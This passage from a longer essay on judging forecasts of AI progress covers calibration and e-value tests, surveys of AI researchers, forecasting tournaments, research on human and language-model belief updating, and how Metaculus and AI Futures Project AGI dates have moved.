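| 40% | 172 |
| 50% | 44 |
| 60% | 20 |

A forecaster with 200 resolved questions, spread evenly over ten probabilities, has 20 at each. An evaluator who tests only her 30% forecasts can reject the hypothesis that she is calibrated only if at least 11 of the 20 events happen or at most one does. If the true rate is 40%, the evaluator has only a 13% chance of rejecting it.

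Counting only resolved questions can also bias the test, because a question about whether a milestone will arrive by 2046 can resolve yes in 2030 but can't resolve no until the end of 2046. In the earlier example of 100 milestones with a 30% chance each of arriving within twenty years, about 16 questions would have resolved after ten years, all of them yes. A calibration diagram of those questions would show events forecast at 30% happening 100% of the time. The evaluator should wait for the deadlines, or compare the 16 arrivals out of 100 with the probability the forecaster originally gave to arrival within ten years.

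### Milestones that share a cause

The figure of 172 applies only if the questions are independent, and AI milestones are far from that. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow over the next decade. If it is fast, each milestone on a list has a 45% chance of arriving, and if it is slow, each has a 15% chance. She correctly gives every milestone 30%. By the end of the decade, though, either about 45% or about 15% of them will have arrived. With 170 milestones, a test that treated them as independent would almost certainly reject her forecasts as miscalibrated in either case.

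The usual correction uses the correlation ρ between the outcomes of any two questions. The n questions then carry as much information about the overall rate as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In this example ρ is about 0.107, so the 170 milestones count for about nine. Adding more milestones hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. Even with a correlation of only 0.02, no list of milestones could be worth more than 50 independent questions, which isn't enough to tell 30% from 40%.

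The evaluator learns more by adding questions whose outcomes depend on different factors, such as questions about elections, epidemics, or AI in a different decade. But these questions test the forecaster's calibration in general, and she may be less well calibrated on AI than on elections.

### Checking after every outcome

Evaluators may not want to wait twenty years to look at the results. But if they repeat an ordinary significance test each time a question resolves, and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, they will reject a calibrated forecaster much more than 5% of the time.

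Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, avoid this with e-values. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. You can think of it as the result of a bet. Suppose the evaluator starts with $1 and suspects that events the forecaster puts at 30% happen 40% of the time. The evaluator multiplies the money by 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, when such an event happens, and by 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, when it doesn't. If 30% is right, the expected multiplier is 0.3 × 1.33 + 0.7 × 0.86, which is 1, so the bets make no profit on average.

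The chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is then at most one in twenty, for the same reason that a coherent forecaster can give at most a 1/x chance to her probability ever growing x-fold. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every outcome and reject the forecaster as soon as it reaches $20. If the true rate is 40%, rejection takes about 140 questions on average. The chance that the total has reached $20 by the 172nd question is roughly 74%, slightly below the 80% chance of rejection with the test that looks only once.

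The evaluator usually won't know which error to bet on, so Arnold and colleagues base each bet on the earlier outcomes and bet nothing on the first ten. They apply this method to the PIT values of whole distributions. The running total also shows when a forecaster went wrong. In their example, a weather forecaster is biased in one direction for half a year and in the other direction for the next half, so a single test at the end of the year might find nothing.

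In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) found errors of this kind in economic models. They tested monthly forecasts of inflation up to a year ahead for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. One family of models was overconfident, and its failures clustered around the financial crisis for the United States and the post-pandemic inflation surge for the euro area. Tests on the full sample often missed such episodes.

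Long horizons weaken the method considerably. A forecaster who predicts twelve months ahead every month makes eleven more forecasts before she learns the first outcome, so the errors can overlap. Grob and colleagues split the forecasts into twelve separate series, bet on each one, and average the results. They also raise the threshold by a factor of e × log(12), or about 6.8. For yearly forecasts made twenty years ahead, the factor would be 8.1, raising the threshold from $20 to $163. After forty years, each of the twenty series would contain about one outcome.

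E-values don't remove the problem of shared causes either. If the forecaster in the fast-or-slow example fixes all her forecasts at 30% on the first day, the evaluator will reach $20 about half the time, although she did nothing wrong. The bets are fair only if she makes each forecast after seeing the earlier outcomes. She should then raise the other milestones from 30% to 37.5% once the first one arrives, or lower them to 27% if it misses its date. But this makes her later forecasts increasingly short-range, so the test provides less evidence about the ones she made at the start.

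### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

Because few long-range questions have resolved, an obvious substitute is to judge forecasters on nearer ones. One of the better-known records comes from 2016, when Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each milestone, the researchers gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success.

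In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the researchers' median answers against events up to 2023, though he admits that such grading is hard and subjective. He counted six milestones they had placed too early and six too late. They were badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then.

This result is less informative than it looks because the sample is small. In Alexander's table, 11 milestones had median dates of 2023 or earlier, and AI had reached five of them. Even if the 11 were independent, five successes would be compatible with a true rate from 17% to 77%. Another nine milestones that were still open at the time had median dates of 2026, so a new grading could now use a larger sample.

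The result also depends on which answers the evaluator scores. The researchers gave AI an even chance of classifying images by 2020 when Grace asked them for a date, but by 2026 when she asked for a probability in ten years' time.

In the summer of 2022, Grace asked the same questions again, mostly of different researchers. This time, according to Alexander, nine milestones came earlier than the median answer and none came late or on time. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened when they answered. For example, AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but their median date for this was 2027.

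The researchers could have misunderstood a question about something that already existed. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. The order in which they expected milestones to be reached correlated only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

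It is fairer to compare the eight early arrivals with all 32 milestones. Counting only the nine that arrived exaggerates the failure, because a milestone that arrives within months of a survey can hardly be late. If the researchers gave each of the 32 less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, they should have expected at most about three early arrivals. If the milestones were independent, the chance of eight or more would be about 1%. The true chance is higher because they weren't independent, as one product accounted for five of the eight, but the forecasts still look poor.

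Oddly, the same kind of expert did very well in 2016 and very badly in 2022. Alexander suspects that many of them gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's expected date moved three years later. If an event happens six years after the first survey, someone who says "about six years" in both surveys will look very well calibrated in the first and foolish in the second. If Alexander is right, the 2016 result was partly luck, and one good round of short forecasts was weak evidence about the next.

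### The existential-risk tournament

In a later tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy can be compared directly with their long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who took part between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions they answered had resolved.

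The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. It reports the probability each group gave to the result AI achieved on each of three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
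| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are treated as four separate yes-or-no questions, an evaluator who bet the experts' probabilities against the superforecasters' would have turned $1 into about $65, well past the $20 threshold. But everyone made these forecasts in 2022, before any of the results, and rapid progress in language models probably explains most of the surprise on all four. If the four are counted as a single surprise, the same bets would have turned $1 into between $2 and $4, which favors the experts on AI but is not conclusive.

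Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, for example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. If an evaluator pooled the subjects, forecasts of too little progress in AI could offset forecasts of too much in climate technology, making the forecasts look calibrated overall. *Calibration with respect to a feature*, such as the subject of the question, is therefore stricter than overall calibration. *Bet on Features* (2026) builds this distinction into sequential tests of quantile forecasts.

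Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This is a problem for using short-range questions as a stand-in for long-range ones, because a forecaster who never expects change can build up an excellent record on such questions but would be slow to anticipate a milestone.

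The tournament's participants disagreed most about the distant future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between short-range accuracy and forecasts of each long-run risk it examined. It therefore found no shared view among the more accurate forecasters that others would have had some reason to adopt.

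This doesn't prove that skill at short questions is useless for long ones. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so the institute could compare accuracy on short questions only with people's beliefs about the risks, not with the accuracy of those beliefs. And 38 questions, some of them closely related, give only a rough measure of skill, which would make a real correlation look weaker than it is.

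### Forecasts that had 25 years to resolve

Few forecasts are old enough and clear enough to test long-range skill directly. Open Philanthropy points out that many past forecasts were too vague to score, and others were about quantities that nobody measures reliably any more. The forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that Tetlock studied are a rare exception.

In 1988, 13 people judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question for a similar list, and also forecast border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had worked on the subject. There were 4 nuclear experts in 1988, and 11 nuclear experts and 9 border experts in 1997. Participants spent only about a minute on each country.

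| Forecasters | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation: experts | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear proliferation: others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders: experts | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders: others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

All four groups were about equally well calibrated. The nuclear experts did better because their forecasts were more informative, with twice the resolution of the other forecasters'. Expertise made no significant difference on border questions. Errors grew with the horizon on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones.

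So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But the nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, yet the statistical comparison of the two groups counts each country at each horizon as a separate case. The researchers also say they gave forecasters easy questions in a placid period of history.

The study also shows how an accurate short-range forecast can lead to an inaccurate long-range one. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 19% chance over ten years and a 41% chance over 25. Most participants who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than this compounding implies. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated at five years and still be far too low at 25 because she hadn't compounded the risk correctly.

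A rare event can turn a good forecasting record into a bad one. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years, compared with 13% from the others. No war came, and the experts' Brier score over the 10- and 25-year questions was 0.01, against 0.06 for the others. If a war had broken out within the first ten years, the experts would have scored 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such risks because it penalizes a tiny probability much more severely than the Brier score does when the event happens.

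The researchers had also hoped to use the experts' better record to choose between the two groups' forecasts for 2047 and 2097. But the groups' probabilities of nuclear war were too similar for the choice to matter, at 29% and 30% within fifty years and 40% and 42% within a hundred.

### From short questions to a distant milestone

Good calibration on short-range questions suggests that a forecaster knows roughly how unsure to be, at least on similar subjects, which is a reason to take her 30% seriously as a probability. But this skill may not carry over to AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 questions on Metaculus, in which the platform's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI.

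Suppose it does carry over perfectly. One forecaster gives a class of milestones a 30% chance of arriving within twenty years, and another gives them 60%. If the hazard is constant, the first expects 1.8% of the remaining milestones to arrive each year and the second expects 4.5%. An evaluator would need roughly 250 independent one-year questions to tell these rates apart with the usual 80% power, compared with about 20 questions that ran for the full twenty years. If the hazard rises as the work nears completion, the early years could look the same under both forecasts.

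A poor record on short-range questions can be more useful than a good one if the questions concern something the long-range forecast depends on. If a forecaster's 30% assumes that AI will improve slowly, and AI repeatedly improves faster than she expected, she has a reason to revise the 30% now. She learns much less from being right that nothing would happen this year.

For example, one of the tournament's questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. A yes would favor the experts by nine to one, but a no would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would hardly help to decide between them.

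## Whether people and language models update too little or too much

Researchers have been able to check whether people update too little or too much on questions that resolve within a few months. Thousands of volunteers revised their forecasts on hundreds of events, and on average they changed them too much. People who distrust an unmoved forecast tend to assume that forecasters change them too little.

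### Tournament forecasters, betting prices and a baseball algorithm

Augenblick and Rabin compared movement with the fall in uncertainty for 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The average volunteer made 119 forecasts on 55 events, and the organizers paid volunteers for taking part rather than for accuracy. Augenblick and Rabin ran the same test on Betfair's prices and on the win probabilities that FanGraphs, a baseball statistics site, calculates during each game.

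| Forecasts | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament volunteers | 291 | 1.20 |
| Betfair prices | 286,257 | 1.046 |
| FanGraphs algorithm | 11,753 | 0.931 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty accounts for. About 64% of the volunteers changed their forecasts too much, and those who made large changes on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit rather than bad luck.

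Chance can't explain why any of the three ratios differs from 1. But with over seven million Betfair prices, even a tiny discrepancy is statistically significant. Once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid price changes that looked like transaction noise, movement was close to the fall in uncertainty. The FanGraphs forecasts moved 7% too little even though an algorithm produced them, so a ratio this close to 1 needn't have a psychological cause.

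The volunteers' 20% excess, too, reflects more than overreaction to news. They made about two forecasts per event, so nearly half of the moves in the data are final jumps to 0% or 100%, which the researchers added to match the outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin also report averages without these jumps, and comparing the two sets of averages shows roughly where the excess arose. About two-fifths came from revisions between forecasts. The other three-fifths came from the final jumps, because people's last forecasts were overconfident. The probabilities in those last forecasts implied an average squared error of about 0.11, but the actual average was about 0.13.

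### Too much movement and too little in the same data

Atanasov and colleagues used data from the same tournament and concluded that forecasters slightly *underreacted*. For 515 people who had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions, they recalculated each series of forecasts with every revision up to 30% larger or smaller, then scored the last forecast in each series. Larger revisions would have helped 65% of these forecasters, and smaller ones would have helped 25%. The median forecaster would have done best with revisions 10% larger.

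The gain would have been tiny, though. Making everyone's revisions 20% to 30% larger reduced the average Brier score by 0.3%, while making them smaller raised it by up to 4%. When Atanasov and colleagues applied Augenblick and Rabin's benchmark in an appendix, they too found excess movement. It averaged 0.074 per question for people who made large revisions and 0.006, which they couldn't clearly distinguish from zero, for people who made small ones.

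Both results can be right. Suppose the available evidence supports a forecast of 20%, but a forecaster carelessly starts at 60% and later moves to 30%. Her squared revision is 0.09 and her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.03, so by that test she has moved three times as much as she should have. Yet she would have done better to move another ten points. The mistake was her first forecast, and advising her to move less would make her later forecast worse.

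Some of the underreaction may also be to the passage of time. About 73% of the questions asked about an event that did not happen by the deadline. Someone who had begun to lower their forecast on such a question would usually have done better by lowering it further.

The most relevant result for a forecaster who keeps saying 30% is about confirmations, where people actively re-entered the same number. Confirmations made up 19% of an average person's forecasts. On a Brier scale from 0 (best) to 2, Atanasov and colleagues estimate that a person who confirmed 37% of the time would score 0.37, against 0.35 for someone who almost never did. The size of revisions mattered more, with estimated scores of 0.39 for revisions averaging 31 points and 0.33 for revisions averaging ten.

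The link between confirmations and poor accuracy was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for scores on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. It wasn't significant among 175 superforecasters either. So confirming a forecast is at most a weak sign of a bad forecaster.

Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others, but how often people revised was the best predictor of how accurate their last forecasts were. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 for the main group, and their average revision was 11 points instead of 20. Atanasov and colleagues don't think other people could catch up just by making smaller revisions, because the best forecasters made small revisions when their earlier forecasts were already good.

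### Weak signals and strong signals

Whether people overreact to news may depend on how informative it is. Earlier laboratory studies mostly found underreaction, but they had hardly tested weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) cites a survey of over 500 experimental treatments in 21 papers, none of which gave subjects a signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

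They therefore ran an experiment with 500 people and 16 signal strengths. Each person started with two equally likely possibilities, then saw a signal that pointed to the right one with a known probability p. The correct response is to give the indicated possibility a probability of p.

People went too far when p was below 60% and not far enough when it was above about 67%. In between, their errors were small. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. If S is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), people behaved on average as though the strength were

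0.88 × S^0.76.

| How often the signal is right (the correct forecast) | Forecast on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

People switched from updating too much to updating too little at a signal strength of 64%, where the evidence is about 1.8 times as likely under one possibility as under the other. They treated a 51% signal as almost twice as strong as it was.

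Augenblick and colleagues attribute this to cognitive imprecision. People can't tell exactly how informative a signal is, so their estimates of its strength are pulled towards a moderate value, much as they misjudge weights and brightness. If that is right, people who judge less carefully should make larger errors in both directions. Subjects with lower scores on a test of careful reasoning did overreact more to weak signals and underreact more to strong ones, and subjects with more practice in the experiment did less of both.

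When people could buy signals, the bias also led them to buy too many weak ones and too few strong ones. In another version of the experiment, people saw several signals and gave too little weight to how many there were.

### Daily news and a decisive result

These results suggest that someone who reads AI news every day will overreact to weak evidence. Suppose she gives a milestone a 30% chance and reads a report that is 1.04 times as likely to appear if the milestone will arrive in time as if it won't. She should move to 30.8%, but on the fitted curve she moves to 31.6%. If she reads reports this weak every day, some favorable and some unfavorable, her forecast will show about 3.6 times as much movement as it should.

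She then sees a result that is 19 times as likely if the milestone will arrive in time as if it won't. Her forecast should rise to 89%, but on the curve it rises only to 76%. She may add the remaining 13 points in later weeks, as others explain what the result means, and a better-informed observer could have predicted the direction of that change. Share prices similarly tend to keep drifting in the same direction after a company announces its earnings, although the stock market as a whole fluctuates too much.

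In the opening example, a good test score was twice as likely if the milestone was coming by 2032 as if it was not. Evidence of that strength is so close to the crossover that, according to the curve, the forecaster would move to about 45%, almost the correct 46%. This experiment gives no reason to expect her to stay at 30%, because imprecision makes people respond too weakly to strong evidence but doesn't stop them from responding.

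News also contains plenty of detail that isn't evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes an experiment in which people revised their probabilities as they read a story containing both real and irrelevant clues. The irrelevant clues tended to pull their probabilities back towards 50%, undoing part of what they had learned. A forecaster at 10% who did this after every irrelevant article would keep raising her forecast without evidence, and her movement would exceed her gain in certainty.

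### Betting and option markets

Augenblick and colleagues worried that the laboratory result might not hold for experienced people with money at stake, so they looked at over five million transactions in a sports betting market and four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Option prices imply probabilities for the index's value on a later date.

They couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time left until the outcome as a rough guide. Today's news is usually weak evidence of where the index will be in three months but strong evidence of where it will be tomorrow. If people misjudge signals as they did in the laboratory, prices should move too much when the outcome is far off and too little when it is close.

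This pattern appeared in both markets. Months before an option expired, its implied probabilities moved back and forth every day although uncertainty was hardly falling. In the last two weeks, movement was no larger than the fall in uncertainty. Over the whole life of an option, movement was still too high.

This is some of the best evidence that whether people update too little or too much depends on the forecast's horizon, and it counts against the suspicion that they update too little on distant questions. But it covers only months and comes from traders who watch prices every day. Prices also reflect how much traders dislike risk, which the researchers had to allow for.

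### The Metaculus crowd

Crowd forecasts on Metaculus look closer to coherent. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found only slight momentum, and only in the busiest questions. The author estimated by eye that the correlation between one day's revision and the next was about 0.1, so a five-point rise would predict a further rise of half a point the next day. The author writes of having "to torture the data" to find even this, and isn't entirely convinced that the momentum is real.

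The analysis used the crowd's median forecast, so it doesn't show how individual members update. The median could update coherently even if some members overreact and others never return to revise their forecasts.

A reader asked whether the author had used log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. Another reader showed that this would have been a mistake, because a coherent forecaster's log-odds are not a martingale. In the opening example, the forecaster's probability averages 30% after the score comes out, but her average log-odds correspond to about 27%. An evaluator who tested log-odds for drift would therefore find a downward trend in coherent forecasts like hers.

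### Language models and new information

Updating is easier to isolate in a language model because an experimenter can ask it the same question with and without a piece of news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, call their version of this test EvolveCast. They took 203 Metaculus questions, used readers' comments to detect when news had probably arrived, and found a matching article from the week before each of those moments. For each of the resulting 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, they compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the crowd's.

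The direction of the models' updates (up, down or no change) matched the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases, when random guessing among the three would give 33%. Yuan and colleagues describe the models' updates as often inconsistent or too conservative. Showing the models all the earlier news as well as the latest item didn't reliably help, and neither did telling them the crowd's forecast.

One model's agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to 49% when the researchers asked it only which way the news should move the forecast. This suggests that the model could often identify the direction of the evidence but couldn't turn it into a revised probability.

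The comparison has several weaknesses. The models rated likelihood from 1 to 10, so a revision of a few percentage points could easily go unrecorded and make them look conservative. A second measure, based on the probabilities the models assigned to the words of their answers, gave similar results. The researchers also converted the crowd's probability into a score that reaches only 0.73 when the crowd is certain, so the sizes of the two revisions aren't directly comparable. The crowd may also have reacted to more than the one article. Finally, all six models had at most eight billion parameters and were far weaker than the best systems of 2026.

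*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested stronger models and also found caution, but in the forecasts themselves rather than in how the models revised them. On betting questions that resolved yes, most models gave lower probabilities than the market, even though their instructions included the market price. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely than the others. The comparison covers only events that happened, so any caution looks like a mistake in hindsight.

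### Language models that argue themselves into a view

A language model can also change its forecast without any new information, just by reasoning at length. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured whether such changes are predictable. For each question they had a second model read the reasoning and estimate the probability it expressed at each stage. Then they fitted a straight line,

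change in probability = M × starting probability + constant.

M should be zero for a coherent reasoner. A positive M means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones. The researchers call this belief entrenchment, and it resembles confirmation bias.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three sets of instructions on three kinds of question. When a model reasoned on its own, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. On forecasting questions, M averaged 0.037 per step of reasoning. At that rate, the gap between a forecast that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% would grow from 60 points to about 62 after one step and 86 after ten.

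Random errors in reading the starting probability can't easily explain this. If the second model's reading of a starting probability is too high, the next change looks too low, so such errors push M below zero.

The abstract lists forecasting among the areas most prone to entrenchment, but the detailed results show the opposite. M averaged 0.103 on questions of opinion and 0.086 on judgments of academic papers, both well above the figure for forecasting. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was statistically significant.

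He and colleagues also found that combinations with scores further from zero produced less accurate forecasts. A score near zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, and a score of 0.04 went with a worse one. The researchers tried to account for differences between models, instructions and types of question, but the association doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors.

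The tournament volunteers' excess movement means their forecasts tended to drift back towards 50%. The models' probabilities tended to spread apart, so the two groups seem to have had roughly opposite biases. But the volunteers were responding to events over weeks, while the models had only their own reasoning. He and colleagues say they have not yet tested how models respond to outside evidence.

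Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a more temporary failure. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers contain no new evidence about the question, so on average the model's probabilities shouldn't change. They drifted for about the first five answers, then settled. Most of this early drift disappeared when the researchers showed the model five of its own independently given answers beforehand.

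This result suggests that when someone repeatedly asks a model for a forecast in one conversation, the first few revisions may reflect the repetition rather than the evidence. However, the task wasn't forecasting, and a stable average doesn't prove that the individual probabilities are coherent.

### Forecasting agents

Newer systems search for information and record a probability as they go. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one that keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence. On 400 past cases from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, it had the best overall score of the agents compared and was the only one that significantly beat a baseline combining crowd forecasts with past frequencies. Murphy says its updates are inspired by Bayes' rule but don't apply it exactly. A good final score also doesn't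 show that the revisions along the way were coherent.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks how two agents revised their forecasts on 408 questions. The forecasts generally improved from first to last, but not at every step, and some revisions were very large. One agent gave a 98% chance that a price would reach $188 in a certain week, because it had found a reported high of $189.33. It later found that the price had to reach that level after the question opened, and lowered its forecast to 45%. Another agent gave a 4% chance that a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun", then raised its forecast to 95%, and the character did say it.

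Under Carlsmith's rule, a coherent forecaster has at most about a 4% chance of ever making either of these moves. A few such moves should occur across 408 questions, so two striking examples are not evidence of incoherence. If such moves were common, the agents' first forecasts would have been far too confident, and the large revisions would have been the right response.

### Evidence on distant questions

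Almost none of this evidence concerns long horizons. The median question in Atanasov's data lasted 81 days. The sports bets and options resolved within hours or months, and the laboratory tasks took minutes. Tetlock's nuclear forecasters looked 25 years ahead, but his study scored their original forecasts, not their revisions.

Professional inflation forecasts come closer. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) uses a European Central Bank survey in which economists forecast inflation four to five years ahead. In three milder episodes, at most 16% of the long-term forecasts were 2.2% or higher. One of these episodes was in 2008, when inflation ran two points above target. In a much larger episode, the economists' forecasts for the coming year peaked at three points above target, and the share of long-term forecasts at 2.2% or higher rose from 4% to 35%.

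About two-thirds of the long-term forecasts stayed below 2.2% through a severe shock. That is reasonable if the economists trusted the central bank to bring inflation back down, but it could also mean that many of them hadn't reconsidered. In the paper's model, only some forecasters review their long-term number in any period, but this is assumed, not measured. Because these are forecasts of a quantity rather than a probability, the movement test would also need each economist's variance.

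The excess movement on short questions therefore doesn't refute the suspicion about distant ones. The tournament's average could include many people who moved too little, because a calibrated forecaster who never returns to a question adds nothing to the average excess. People also have a reason to return soon to a question that closes in three months, but nothing similar prompts them to reconsider a forecast for a deadline twenty years away.

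The laboratory results suggest how the same person could update both too much and too little. Suppose a forecaster is at 30% with twenty years left, so her weekly revisions should typically be about 1.4 points. If she follows the news every week and the fitted curve describes her, her revisions will be about 2.4 points, and her forecast will show almost three times the proper movement. If she instead looks once a year, the year's evidence taken as a single signal is close to the crossover, and the curve predicts a revision of about ten points, which is about the right size. But a year's evidence usually consists of many small items, and people in the experiment gave too little weight to the number of signals, so she would probably move less than ten points. If she never looks, her forecast won't move at all, even if she would have judged the news well.

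## How forecasts of advanced AI have moved

Some forecasters have published dates for advanced AI long enough for readers to apply these tests. The longest records come from the Metaculus crowd, the AI Futures Project, and Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks a panel of experts questions about AI. In several of these records, the forecast date barely moved for a year or more while AI improved quickly.

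When a forecast date for advanced AI barely moves despite progress, the forecasters may have underreacted. But they may also have expected the progress, or decided that more steps remained than they had thought. The progress may only have offset the time that passed without the milestone. The earlier and later forecasts may also come from different questions or different people.

### A crowd median near 2033

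In December 2024, the median date among 1,437 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was January 2032. Two months later, the median was April 2030. By the end of October 2025 it had moved later, to June 2033, according to figures shown beside a related question by the user Anthony (2020).

The Metaculus median then stayed almost still for nine months. Longterm Wiki, a site that stores copies of Metaculus questions, recorded a median of April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March. In July the median was October 2032, but it had jumped to November 2030 in a copy of Metaculus dated 26 October 2026.

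A coherent forecaster's median can drift predictably, so it is better to track the probability that advanced AI arrives by a fixed date. Metaculus publishes the dates by which the crowd gives a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arrival. Drawing a straight line between neighboring dates gives a rough probability of arrival by the start of 2032.

| Copy from | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Chance by January 2032 |
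|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 50% |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 55% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 42% |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 55% |

The squares of these three revisions add up to about 0.036. If information arrived evenly over the seven years from December 2024 to the deadline, a coherent forecaster would have expected a sum of about 0.065 over the 22 months. The crowd's sum was about half that, which is not unusual for a single series of forecasts.

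The crowd also became more optimistic than the rise from 50% to 55% suggests. Given its December 2024 distribution, 22 months without a general AI system should have lowered its forecast for 2032 to about 40%. The final forecast was about 15 points higher, as if the crowd had seen evidence that was almost twice as likely to appear if the system will arrive in time as if it won't.

The probability also rose during the quiet stretch, but by less. In October 2025 the crowd gave a 50% chance of arrival by June 2033. Nine months with no arrival and no other evidence should have lowered this to about 47%, but by July 2026 the median was eight months earlier, which puts the chance by June 2033 at around 52%. So the crowd did respond to the progress of those months. A move from 47% to 52% requires only that the progress, taken together, be about 1.2 times as likely if the milestone arrives by June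 2033 as if it doesn't.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* concerns a less demanding milestone. Its median forecast was December 2026 in December 2024, had slipped to August 2028 by July 2026, and was September 2027 in the October copy. Over the same period, the date by which the crowd gave a 75% chance moved only from early October to early November 2029. The December 2024 forecast had put nearly half of its probability before late October 2026. Since no such system had arrived by then, the chance of one by early October 2029 should, without other evidence, have fallen from 75% to about 52%.

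Part of this apparent optimism probably comes from forecasters who have not returned to update their dates. In the October 2026 copy, a quarter of the probability lies before 23 September 2026, about a month before the date of the copy, although the question was still open. Some of that probability may instead come from forecasters who think an existing system already qualifies. If we discard the probability on past dates and rescale the rest, the chance of arrival by November 2029 is about 66% rather than 75%.

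Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians can't properly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the general system. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to treat the crowd as one forecaster.

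For the same reason, the Metaculus record can't show whether forecasters there underreacted. The number of people forecasting general AI grew by about a third between December 2024 and October 2026, and the published medians don't separate the effect of newcomers from the effect of existing forecasters changing their minds.

### Two years at 2027

The AI Futures Project's record tracks the same people's forecasts over time and often includes their reasons. The following medians are for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland is Daniel Kokotajlo's colleague.

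| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| Winter of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

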